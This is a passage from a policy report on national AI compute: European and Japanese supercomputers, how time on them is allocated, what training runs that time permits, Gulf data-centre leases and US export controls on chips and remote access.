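JUPITER's design makes a job of that size possible, at least in principle. The TOP500 benchmark is a single calculation spread over nearly the whole machine, though it takes hours and a training run takes weeks. JUPITER's network is also as fast per chip as that of the 12,288-chip cluster on which *BaGuaLu-2* (2026) tests training software, but that cluster's chips are half as fast, so they need less network speed.

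In more modest published tests on JUPITER itself, Raffi and colleagues ran jobs of up to about 2,000 chips. They measured about 75 percent efficiency for the layouts that suit large models, compared with 80 to 95 percent on the other supercomputers. These figures compare each job with the smallest test of the same layout, so they leave out losses already present in that test.

A job's speed also depends on where it sits in the machine. JUPITER's chips are in 25 groups of up to 960, and the direct links between any two groups can carry only about a sixteenth of what a full group can send. Traffic can detour through other groups, but it then competes with other users' jobs. A 224-chip job spread over several groups took about 15 percent longer when other jobs ran alongside it. When the scheduler placed its servers four to a switch, the delay fell to 5 percent.

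Isambard-AI belongs to the same HPE Cray EX family as Alps, and its builders designed it for AI from the start. *Isambard-AI* (2024) describes two all-flash storage systems and access through web-based tools familiar to cloud GPU users. The machine has about 5,400 chips, only slightly more than the largest block used for Apertus.

### AI factories: FRONTia and HammerHAI

Japan's FRONTia is the clearest case of a national system built for training. Its 27,500 GPUs would fill about 380 NVL72 racks, connected by Nvidia's Spectrum-X Ethernet. Each rack would join 72 chips with fast links, while JUPITER joins them in groups of four. FRONTia's advantage is only in its design for now, because Nvidia gives no speed for the network between racks and nobody can measure it until the machine is built.

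The name "AI factory" also covers much smaller machines. HammerHAI in Stuttgart, a €55 million system for European researchers and companies, will use Nvidia's GB200 NVL4 units, according to its builder, HPE. Each unit joins only four GPUs by fast links, as a JUPITER server does, although HPE calls the architecture rack-scale. HammerHAI's InfiniBand network is suited to training, but the system is small. HPE's figure of more than 15 exaflops in 4-bit arithmetic implies around 750 GPUs, enough to adapt existing models or train small ones.

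### Pools of GPUs at several providers

India's programme can support a training run only as large as the biggest block of well-connected chips that one provider will give to one customer. A realistic block might be the size of the A.X K1 cluster, whose 1,536 H200s would deliver about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days at a third of peak performance. If the programme's pool were made of such blocks, it could train more than 20 models at once with that much compute each, but it couldn't train one model with 20 times as much.

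Korea's national total has the same weakness, since it is divided among many owners, although the A.X K1 cluster itself was a single block.

A rented cluster can have a fast network. The Allen Institute's cluster, also called Jupiter, has 1,024 H100s in Texas and is run by the cloud company Cirrascale. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), each GPU has a 400-gigabit InfiniBand connection, twice the speed of the one on the German JUPITER. A government that rents GPUs could ask for the same, but its contract has to specify the network and the size of the block as well as the number of chips.

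### Adapting a machine built for simulation

Scientific supercomputers have fast networks because simulations of weather or materials, like AI training, spread one calculation over thousands of chips. These machines' storage, software and schedules fit AI training less well.

Storage caused much of the early trouble on Alps. A training run reads small pieces of a huge dataset, 63 terabytes in the case of Apertus, from thousands of processes at once. On the shared disk system, other users' jobs made training speed fluctuate. Speed became much steadier after CSCS moved the data to flash storage and sent checkpoints, which are large and written in one go, to ordinary disks.

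The software needed more work. Supercomputing centres traditionally maintain one set of programs for everyone, but AI researchers change theirs constantly. CSCS let users bring their own in containers, which package a program with everything it needs. Its engineers also traced crashes to flaws in the Linux kernel and an Nvidia compiler, and found a fault in the network software that slowed large jobs. HPE, which built the machine, and Nvidia helped with the repairs.

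Shared machines also make it hard to run one job without interruption. In the middle of the Apertus 1.5 project, another project needed all of Alps for about two weeks, and training continued only at night and at weekends. To cope with interruptions, CSCS chained jobs together, so that each one saves a checkpoint shortly before its time runs out and the next resumes from there. It can also move servers between groups of users by changing software settings, as it did to give Apertus more chips when a deadline approached.

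*Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that speed varied widely between runs in tests on Alps and an American supercomputer, even with the whole system reserved, and attributes this to network congestion or slow storage.

Experience carries over from one campaign to the next. In the second campaign, engineers solved two network faults that resembled earlier ones, and did so faster. The tuned 70-billion-parameter run matched its predecessor's speed per chip while handling passages of text twice as long. CSCS has published many of its solutions, so other centres can copy some of them. But the first campaign took about eight months, not counting preparations that had begun the year before.

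### Can't any modern Nvidia cluster train?

Nvidia sells the same chips for training and inference, so a government that buys a cluster for inference can generally also train small and medium-sized models on it. A single eight-GPU server can fine-tune a modest open-weight model, and a thousand well-connected H100s were enough to train OLMo 2.

TX-GAIN is the counterexample. It has 632 modern H100s, but the largest run in the Lincoln Laboratory paper used 256 of them for a model with only 350 million parameters, one two-hundredth the size of Apertus. The researchers may not have wanted to train a larger model, but if they had tried to train one with 70 billion parameters, the 25-gigabit links would have left the chips idle most of the time. Such links are adequate for inference, so a buyer who only wants to serve models has good reason to save money on the network.

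An owner can sometimes install a faster network later, if the servers have room for it and are in the same building. The upgrade is much easier than moving chips between cities, but it still takes money and time, and may also require new storage. Switching a training cluster to inference is far easier.

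## Who gets time on public AI supercomputers, and what do they run?

Hundreds of projects usually share a public AI supercomputer, and most get too little time on it to train a large model. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and its partner countries buy supercomputers, has split its machines among 2,334 projects in five years. Its biggest prize for building one AI model is 2.5 percent of its computing capacity for a year. An exception is Japan's FRONTia, which is mainly for a single national model effort and won't open until 2028.

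### How Europe allocates its machines

Programmes measure awards in GPU-hours, each of which is one accelerator working for one hour. An H100 running at a third of its peak speed performs about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a million H100-hours come to a little over 10^24 FLOP. Older chips perform fewer FLOP per hour. The A100s in Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer, perform about a third as many as an H100.

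Small companies and start-ups working on AI pay nothing for computing time, while other firms pay for what they use, according to *Access calls for AI Factories*, a guide from LUMI, the EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland. Beginners can apply for a small "Playground" allowance and get access within two working days. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* offers up to 50,000 GPU-hours over at most three months, enough to run about 23 GPUs continuously for that time. That is plenty for adapting a modest open-weight model. Companies that need more can apply for Large Scale access, which lasts three, six or twelve months.

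These companies compete for a limited part of each machine's time, because EuroHPC allocates only a share of it and host countries allocate the rest. Industrial AI projects can take up to 30 percent of EuroHPC's share, according to Adra (2025), the European association for AI, data and robotics. If EuroHPC's share were half of a machine's time, it could give industrial AI at most 15 percent of the total.

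Scientists, public bodies and companies in EU research projects can apply through a separate call for scientific AI projects, which offers six months of access (EuroHPC JU, 2025). Reviewers judge proposals on excellence, innovation and quality of implementation, and those that pass get time in the order they arrived.

Very large projects can apply for Extreme Scale access, which covers LUMI, Leonardo, Spain's MareNostrum 5 and Germany's JUPITER. It is open to scientists, companies and public administrations (LUMI, *EuroHPC JU Extreme Scale call open*), and awards last a year. There are two deadlines a year, and peer review takes six months (EU Space, 2026). A team that just misses a deadline could wait a year for an answer, while the compute used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold.

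One Large Scale proposal can request at most 4,644,864 GPU-hours on MareNostrum 5, according to a copy of the call on the grants website Granted. That is about 12 percent of a year on the machine's 4,480 H100s. A monthly limit of 339,000 GPU-hours also applies, equal to 464 chips running non-stop. At that rate the full award would take nearly 14 months, but awards last no more than 12, so a company could use about 4.1 million GPU-hours, or 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

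That is a large number of GPU-hours in total. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million to train its V3 model (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). DeepSeek used H800s, a variant of the H100 with slower links between chips, and finished in about two months. At MareNostrum's monthly limit, the same number of GPU-hours would take more than eight months.

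### The largest awards

Some projects get time outside the ordinary calls. OpenEuroLLM (2025), a consortium building open models for all official EU languages, became the first AI project with "strategic access" to several EuroHPC centres, receiving over 10 million GPU-hours. The time is spread across LUMI, Leonardo, MareNostrum 5 and JUPITER, and some of it is used for experiments with smaller models.

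EuroHPC has also run competitions. Its Large AI Grand Challenge offered up to four winners 2 million GPU-hours each on LUMI or Leonardo to train a model of at least 30 billion parameters from scratch, according to Data Phoenix. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge of 2026 has one winner and requires a model of at least 400 billion parameters. A private company had to lead each bid, and applicants had to have developed models of over 100 billion parameters, according to CINECA's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”*. In June the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026).

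The table converts these awards into FLOP, assuming a third of peak speed. The shares for OpenEuroLLM and EUROPA are based on the roughly 54,000 accelerators in the four big EuroHPC machines. The last row shows the smallest amount of time a customer can buy on Lux, a new American machine.

| Award | GPU-hours | Share of a year on its machines | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Lane maximum, on MareNostrum 5 | 50,000 | 0.1% | 6 × 10^22 |
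| Large AI Grand Challenge, per winner | 2 million | about 2% | about 8 × 10^23 |
| Large Scale, most usable in a year on MareNostrum 5 | 4.1 million | 10% | 5 × 10^24 |
| OpenEuroLLM, over four machines | over 10 million | about 2% | 4 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 |
| EUROPA | up to about 12 million | up to 2.5% | up to 10^25 |
| Lux, smallest purchase | 1.4 million | 4% | 4 × 10^24 |

The EUROPA figure is an upper estimate because it assumes that the 2.5 percent applies to whole machines. If it applies only to EuroHPC's share of them, the consortium would get perhaps half as much. Even the higher figure is about half the estimated training compute of GPT-4 and a fiftieth of Grok 4's.

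### How sharing limits the size of a model

A rule of thumb that DeepMind researchers published in 2022 makes it possible to work out the largest model that an award can train. They found that a model makes good use of its training compute if it sees about 20 tokens for every parameter. Putting that into the formula for training compute gives:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × (20 × parameters) = 120 × parameters²

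largest model ≈ √(training compute / 120)

Model size scales with the square root of training compute, so a team with a hundredth of the compute can train a model a tenth of the size. The table applies this to a full year of JUPITER, assuming that all 23,536 chips train continuously at a third of peak speed and that every project gets an equal share.

| Projects sharing JUPITER | Chips per project, all year | FLOP per project | Largest model (parameters) |
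|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,536 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.4 trillion |
| 10 | 2,354 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 450 billion |
| 100 | 235 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 140 billion |
| 500 | 47 | 5 × 10^23 | 60 billion |

The last column is generous because it leaves no compute for experiments or failed runs, and because developers now usually train on far more text than the rule suggests. South Korea's A.X K1, for example, was trained on about 300 tokens per active parameter. That took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, so 1% of JUPITER's annual compute would be just about enough to train one such model.

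By the same rule, a EUROPA model that used all of its 400 billion parameters for every token would need about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, at least twice what the consortium can expect. A mixture of experts would need much less compute per token. With 33 billion active parameters, as in A.X K1, it could train on 50 trillion tokens using 10^25 FLOP. EUROPA can therefore reach the required size, but its parameter count will be a poor measure of how close the model comes to the frontier.

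Ordinary awards are much smaller. EuroHPC awarded more than 145 million node-hours in its first five years, according to EuroHPC JU's *Five Years of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2025). A node is one server, typically with four accelerators if it has any. The average is about 62,000 node-hours per project. In *EuroHPC Compute Grant*, vantuan5644, a member of a winning team, describes a similar award of 60,000 node-hours over six months on MeluXina, a machine in Luxembourg with A100 chips. That would keep about 55 chips busy and deliver 9 × 10^22 FLOP, enough for a model of about 27 billion parameters by the rule above.

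No published EuroHPC award comes anywhere near the frontier-scale threshold of 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

### What the machines run

The examples in EuroHPC's press release are mostly simulations, though it doesn't give the split of the 145 million node-hours between simulation and AI. The most prominent example models the whole Earth system at a resolution of about one kilometre. It ran on JUPITER and won the Gordon Bell Prize for Climate Modelling. Others cover airflow around aircraft and the regional effects of climate change.

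The four winners of the Large AI Grand Challenge received a total of 8 million GPU-hours, or about 2 million node-hours on machines with four accelerators per server. That is 1.4 percent of everything EuroHPC awarded in the five years. This share understates the role of AI, because other projects also trained or used models, and the calls aimed at companies only opened in April 2025. Awarded hours can also differ from hours used, since projects can start late or leave part of their time unused.

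National shares go to similar work. The first project listed among the winners of Finland's seventh Extreme Scale call for LUMI simulates the region of space that Earth's magnetic field dominates, according to LUMI.

Demand for AI computing time is strong enough that the Large Scale call had to close MareNostrum 5 and the GPU part of LUMI to new awards. The call accepts training, fine-tuning and large inference experiments, so the amount of training can't be inferred from how full the machines are.

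HammerHAI, the AI factory in Stuttgart, gives a better idea of the typical customer. In *Sovereign AI factory in Germany wins startups with no lock-in* (Faye, 2026), Bastian Koller, who heads the centre that runs it, says "we focus especially on SMEs and startups". Some of these customers know what they want, and others need help getting started. The centre gives each one a regular contact person and tries to make it easy to move to a commercial cloud later. Koller worries about a sophisticated system that "nobody will use" because its builders ignored what users need. The new machine will draw about 700 kilowatts, around 4 percent of JUPITER's power, which suits these customers.

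interface, a European policy think tank, similarly describes AI factories as a subsidised entry point for researchers, small firms and start-ups. Outside the EuroHPC network, many of the national projects that CNAS tracks have comparable terms. France, for example, opens its Adastra partition to academic and industrial researchers through the national allocation scheme. Abu Dhabi's cloud is for government and regulated industries, so its customers are more likely to want inference than long training runs.

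### Lux: half for science, half for sale

The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) in Tennessee, part of the US Department of Energy's laboratory system, divides time on its Lux supercomputer differently. Lux opened to scientific users in November 2026 and has more than 4,000 AMD MI355X accelerators. AMD paid part of the cost. According to OLCF, half of the 3.5 million node-hours available each year go to the Genesis Mission, the department's programme to speed up science with AI, and the other half are for sale. AMD will use some of the paid half for development and testing and offer some to partners.

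AMD's announcement names three areas of Genesis work on Lux: fusion power plant design, AI models for materials and manufacturing, and forecasts of river flow and water supply in the Tennessee Valley. If these were the only projects, each could use about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP a year, not far short of GPT-4's training compute. More will probably join, since TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* reports 297 Genesis projects in the first year. Nobody is training a general-purpose model on Lux, and the mission's aims explain this better than the supply of chips does.

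The paid half is more open to big training runs than the European calls. Customers must buy at least 175,000 node-hours for six months, and can use them for jobs of any size up to nearly the whole machine. The minimum is enough to run 3,200 accelerators for 18 days, or about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A European company with the largest award on MareNostrum 5 gets about as much compute but has to spread it over a year.

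A customer who bought the entire paid half of Lux's hours would get about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly below the frontier-scale threshold, and would need the whole machine for nearly five months to use it. Lux could deliver only 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Such a purchase is unlikely because AMD has its own plans for those hours.

### Share the machine or reserve it?

The argument for reserving a machine for one team is that a hundred teams each training a 20-billion-parameter model will produce little that they couldn't download for free, because companies with far more compute release open-weight models of that size. One team with all the chips could at least try to train something that isn't available elsewhere. Long awards make the problem worse, since a model that takes a year to train on a few hundred chips is out of date by the time it is finished.

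Reserving a machine for one training run immediately shuts out its other users. A run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would occupy all of JUPITER for about 75 days even if nothing went wrong, and the experiments beforehand could easily take just as long. Climate scientists would lose months on a machine that has few substitutes in Europe, whereas an AI company can rent chips from a cloud provider. Sharing the machine also gives many teams practice with large systems, and a few failures among hundreds of projects do little harm.

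Governments have rarely given most of a large machine to one model. Among machines already running, Switzerland's Alps has probably come closest. Training the first Apertus model took about 6 percent of a year's time on Alps, and its largest jobs used nearly two-fifths of the chips at once. That concentrates more of a machine on one model than any European Large Scale award does. But other users kept most of Alps, and one of them displaced the training of Apertus's successor for a time.

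Japan is going further by using FRONTia to concentrate effort on a national model. The country's GENIAC programme, by contrast, supports many companies at once, and 22 of those it had selected for data projects attended a July 2026 workshop on working with FRONTia. Noetra plans a team of about 100 engineers and researchers for the national model in the first year, according to GENIAC (2026). AIST leads a parallel programme in five areas, from robotics to speech, whose findings are meant to improve the model. Some of the machine's computing time may go to research, but its main purpose is to develop the national model.

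Most existing machines are better shared than reserved for one user. Isambard-AI, ABCI 3.0 and Alps would each miss the frontier-scale threshold even if a government removed every other user. JUPITER might just reach it, but this would displace a great deal of science. Reserving makes more sense for a new machine like FRONTia, which has no existing users to displace and has enough chips to make a difference.

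The EU's planned gigafactories would be big enough too. But EuroHPC JU and several member states intend to buy computing time from them for public and private users, and share it out much as they do today (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Whether any European team could train on a whole site would depend on how many hours governments buy and whether they buy them in one block or in small pieces. The operators will presumably sell the remaining time to commercial customers.

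## What happens when foreign labs rent the data centres?

Leasing to American companies could bring frontier-scale hardware to the Gulf before Japan's FRONTia opens, but the tenants would decide how most of it is used. Stargate UAE is a cluster near Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI and other partners. Its first 200 megawatts would power about 230,000 H100-equivalents if its chips did as much computation per watt as those in xAI's Colossus 2. At a third of peak speed, they could deliver 6.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, more than FRONTia. The United Arab Emirates would then host frontier-scale hardware that its own engineers might never use to train anything.

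OpenAI has also announced Stargate projects in Norway, the UK and India, with private partners. The Gulf deals are a better test of what a state gains, because the state or a member of the ruling family controls the local partner.

### Four kinds of control

A government that calls a data centre sovereign may mean that the chips are on its territory, that a national body owns them, that national staff operate them, or that a national body decides what runs on them. A host country can apply its own laws to the site and, in an emergency, shut it down. Owners collect the rent and can resell the chips. Operators hold the administrator accounts and learn how to keep a large machine working. To train its own model, a country needs control over what runs on at least a large block of chips for several months.

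| Data centre | Location | Owner | Operator | Who decides what runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | Germany | European and German public bodies | Jülich Supercomputing Centre | Public bodies and their reviewers |
| Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud | UAE | Abu Dhabi government | Oracle | Mainly the government |
| Stargate UAE | UAE | G42 leads the project; chip ownership unclear | OpenAI and Oracle, as announced in 2025 | Mainly the tenants |
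| Oxagon, Nebius's half | Saudi Arabia | DataVolt owns the site | DataVolt runs the site | Nebius and its customers |
| Aleria's US cluster | United States | Aleria, a UAE company | Unclear | Aleria |

Storing data locally protects it less than it seems to. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) traces G42's security measures partly to the American Cloud Act of 2018, which requires companies such as Amazon and Microsoft to hand over customer data under a criminal subpoena even if they store it abroad. Abu Dhabi's government pays for its sovereign cloud and keeps the data in the emirate, but the operator is American, so the same law may apply. CNAS concludes that a national data centre built to avoid relying on American cloud companies still relies on American technology at another layer.

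### Stargate UAE

The UAE-US AI Campus near Abu Dhabi is a plan for up to 5 gigawatts of data centres, and Stargate UAE is its 1-gigawatt first phase, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). Stargate UAE will cost $30 billion, and its first 200 megawatts were due in 2026.

Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) reports that in August an executive at Khazna Data Centers, which is building the site, said two 100-megawatt buildings were enclosed and would go to customers this year. In late October The National reported that it was still unclear how far the work had progressed. Everything beyond the first phase was only planned.

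The war with Iran has already changed the plan. Iranian strikes in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that people familiar with the project expect a network of smaller sites instead of one campus, with air defences and some buildings underground. But G42 said work was progressing as planned.

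Dispersal would make a very large training run harder but do little harm to inference, which accounts for most of the uses the partners describe. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the finished cluster could connect every UAE government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. The UAE's ambassador in Washington said the campus could "serve roughly half the world's population", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). In November the state oil company ADNOC agreed to run OpenAI's models on inference hardware inside the UAE, which keeps the processing in the country, though OpenAI still owns the models.

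### Humain's tenants

Humain is Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. Since November the kingdom's Public Investment Fund has owned 51 percent of it and the oil company Saudi Aramco 49 percent, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. Humain wants 1.7 gigawatts of capacity in 2027 and about 3 gigawatts by 2030, but its firm orders are far smaller.

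| Project | Announced | Status in autumn 2026 | Tenant's share | What the host's side keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 1,000 MW | First 200 MW due in 2026; none confirmed running | No firm figure for OpenAI | Site, power supply and any capacity G42 reserves |
| Humain's Nvidia order | 84 MW | First 14 MW due by the end of the year | 50 MW for an unnamed US client | 34 MW for Humain Cloud |
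| Oxagon, first stage | 100 MW | Under construction | Up to 50 MW for Nebius | The other 50 MW |
| xAI and Humain | 500 MW | Planned | Unclear | Unclear; Humain also has a stake in xAI |

The Humain rows may overlap, since the companies haven't said where all the Nvidia chips will go.

Humain plans to receive about 6,000 Blackwell chips first and about 21,000 of the newer Rubin chips from mid-2027. The Rubin order still depends on final agreements, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The American client would take 50 of the 70 megawatts of Rubin hardware, or about 15,000 chips. At 6.7 H100-equivalents per Rubin chip, a ratio derived from FRONTia's published figures, the client would have about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Humain Cloud would have about 55,000, counting each Blackwell as 2.5.

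Humain Cloud's share would be more than twice the size of JUPITER. The 6,000 Rubin chips in that share could alone deliver about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, above the current frontier-scale threshold of 5 × 10^25. But Humain intends to rent this capacity to AI companies, government bodies and businesses.

The state has less direct control at Oxagon, an industrial zone on the Red Sea. DataVolt will own and operate the site, which it is developing with Humain. Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, has signed a preliminary agreement for up to half of the first stage, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). Nebius rents out computing power, so its customers would decide how up to half of the chips are used. Capacity is due from late 2027 under the October agreement, whereas CNA's *Saudi AI firms Humain, DataVolt partner for data center* gave 2028 in August.

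Humain is also an investor in xAI, a company it may host. It put in $3 billion in February 2026, a few months after the two companies announced a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia, according to TAG24's *Elon Musk's xAI scores massive investment from Saudi Arabia's Humain*. Humain described itself as a "significant minority shareholder". That stake entitles it to part of any profit but doesn't in itself give it xAI's models or a say in training.

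### Aleria: a UAE firm with chips in America

Aleria is an Emirati company that plans to install chips in the United States, the reverse of the usual arrangement. It will begin with 8,640 Blackwell Ultra chips and later expand to 16,000 under that plan, according to The National. It will also receive some of Nvidia's Rubin systems in the UAE. Aleria grew out of International Holding Company, a conglomerate chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who also controls G42 and is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

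The initial American order would fill 120 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks and amount to about 22,000 H100-equivalents, slightly less than JUPITER. If the chips ran in one cluster at a third of peak speed, they could deliver about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, just above the frontier-scale threshold. Aleria's chief executive, Eric Leandri, argues that sovereignty depends on controlling the software, and that having the chips or keeping data in a particular place is not enough. By his test, a cluster in America can serve the UAE better than one near Abu Dhabi that OpenAI runs, if the UAE controls the American cluster's software.

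His test leaves out the law that applies where the chips are located. Chips that stay in the United States need no export licence, but American authorities have more power over them than over chips in Abu Dhabi. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's newest models also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. A UAE company could therefore train a frontier model in the United States only as long as the US government allowed it, even if the company fully controlled the software.

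### Conditions on exported chips

American licences have come with political and commercial conditions as well as security rules. According to Reuters, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for chips. G42 promised to match in the United States what it builds in the UAE.

In October 2025 Washington cleared chips for use in the UAE, but only by American companies such as Oracle. G42 already had locked-down buildings, used hardware only from Western suppliers, and kept its computing equipment separate from the cameras and cooling systems. Semafor noted that G42 therefore had few further security improvements to offer.

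A month later, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* gives no details of these). At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, that is up to about 88,000 H100-equivalents each. Humain's Nvidia order is nearly twice that, though the American client might get approval for its own part.

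In July 2026 a new rule replaced case-by-case licences for some buyers of advanced chips in the UAE. The chips can now enter without a licence if the final recipient and all end users are on an approved list, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026). The list includes UAE government agencies and eight American companies, among them OpenAI, Oracle, Microsoft and xAI. UAE state-owned corporations don't count as government agencies and have to apply separately.

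G42 and its cloud division, Core42, are on the list for only 270 days, until April 2027, unless they become "U.S. companies" or obtain a renewal. Export-control experts told EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) that they had never seen such a clause and didn't know how a company could satisfy it. Incorporating in an American state might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority stake, which it had already discussed in exploratory talks.

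The condition would be unusually damaging for the UAE, because G42, the country's leading AI firm, could keep its supply of chips and still stop being Emirati-owned.

### Washington's say over who may rent

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends American export controls to the customers of foreign data centres. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS, wants to stop Chinese companies and others under export restrictions from renting chips abroad that they can't import (BIS (2026)). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives these companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP.

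A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation:

H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

At a third of peak speed, 760 H100s would perform about 2 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough for a run like South Korea's A.X K1 without triggering this rule, but a run the size of GPT-4's would take nearly three years on that many chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule counts linked data centres together, so a company can't avoid the limit by renting a little from each of several sites that work as a single pool. BIS also says that an older rule requires a licence if a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power.

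Suppliers have to obtain evidence that the data centre checks its customers and who controls them. If the operator refuses to provide it, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. The operator of an installed cluster also needs an American licence if the cluster later starts serving restricted customers above the limit, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The same restriction would apply to a public supercomputer in Europe whose chips were bought under the new rule, whoever owns it.

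Enforcement is harder than stopping a shipment. Operators that already serve restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence, and the main penalty for not getting one is limits on future exports. The legal basis may also be weak. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was a service outside its export rules, and it had backed a bill in Congress to extend its authority. A court might take its support for the bill as evidence that it lacked the power.

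The same rule favours American tenants over national owners in some countries. Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, but recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Brazilian state laboratory would need a licence for a cluster that an American company could build in Brazil without one.

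### Income, leverage and skills

A host country's best bargaining advantage is fast construction, because it can ask for something in return for getting a foreign lab's chips running sooner. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the value of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. In its model, a one-year delay in the United States costs more than $500 million, or over 5 percent of the site's lifetime value, which is a bigger loss than a doubling of electricity prices would cause. A typical project took about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, the fastest of the ten, compared with 24 in the United States.

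The UAE's advantage would shrink if war slowed its projects. In the same model, an 18-month delay drops it from the top group to fourth place. The paper describes its assumptions as contestable, so the ranking is less reliable than the general finding that delays weaken a country's position.

The host's income depends on which assets it owns. At the prices in the model, a full 100-megawatt site of Blackwell chips would take in nearly $200 million a month from selling computing time. If the tenant owns the chips, the host instead earns rent on the buildings and sells electricity. Humain's latest loans provide up to SR1.1 billion (about $290 million) for about 25 megawatts of GPUs and SR1.4 billion for substations and grid connections that could serve up to a gigawatt. The chips will lose value within a few years, but the grid connections will still be useful to the next tenant.

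The host also pays for power and defence that the lease doesn't cover. Stargate UAE's first gigawatt would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres do now, and the UAE is building solar, battery and gas plants to meet the demand. It also has to defend sites that Iran has threatened because of their American connections.

Gulf states may gain some influence over the tenants by investing in them. Regional funds are reportedly discussing joining OpenAI's next financing round, which could raise $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Lee (2026), *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. OpenAI would have reason to keep such investors happy, perhaps with early access or better prices, but much less reason to teach them how to train competing models.

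Hosts have so far gained skills mainly in building data centres and using models. In WAM's *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress* (2026), an OpenAI manager said that the partnership gives Emirati employees tools to build applications and learn engineering. These skills could greatly benefit the economy. But pretraining takes different experience, such as finding the fault that slows a job on thousands of chips, and a tenant's own engineers would normally do that work.

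Some American strategists want this division. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) recommends keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies while giving other partners less powerful computing. It also recommends supplying useful applications, partly to reduce demand for sovereign frontier clusters. These are one researcher's proposals, and the Gulf deals are larger than a cautious reading of them would allow. The licence conditions still support the division, because they let Washington slow any host that uses American chips in ways it dislikes.

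Leasing can still help a host that keeps part of the site for itself. Rent and long contracts make it easier to borrow, and Humain says it intends to use customers' commitments to attract outside finance. A host needs about 17,600 H100-equivalents to meet the frontier-scale threshold, only 8 percent of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts. If a lab has already completed an undisclosed run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, the host would need about 45 percent, which few tenants would give up for three months.

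### How to tell whether ability has moved

Power capacity, chip deliveries and the nationality of the data centre's owner are weak evidence of a country's ability to train models. A contract that reserved a specific block of chips, linked by a fast network, for an institution in the host country would be better evidence, especially if the block were large enough for a frontier-scale run and the foreign lab couldn't take it back at short notice. Access to spare hours would be weak evidence, because a long training run can't depend on the lab's idle periods.

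The experience of local staff would be another sign. Engineers who hold administrator rights, repair failed training jobs and later lead projects elsewhere keep what they have learned after a foreign tenant's lease ends. The number of people trained to use ChatGPT would not measure this.

The clearest proof that a host country had gained its own training capacity would be a large model that a local team had pretrained on the site, with its training compute published and its weights held by the host. A second model would be stronger evidence, since a single project can depend on outside consultants. It would also matter whether the team could keep working after a tenant left or an American approval lapsed. G42 will face a version of that test in April 2027, when it has to renew its approval, become American in some sense, or go back to applying for licences.

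## What have state-backed training runs produced, and with how much compute?

Teams with government support in South Korea, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates have trained large language models from scratch. Their final pretraining runs took between 10^24 and 7 × 10^24 FLOP, 70 to 500 times less than the estimate for Grok 4. The best of these models, South Korea's Motif 3, trails only American and Chinese models on a widely used index. South Korea has the most training runs to compare, because its government pays several companies to compete and some of them publish their training details.

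### South Korea's tournament

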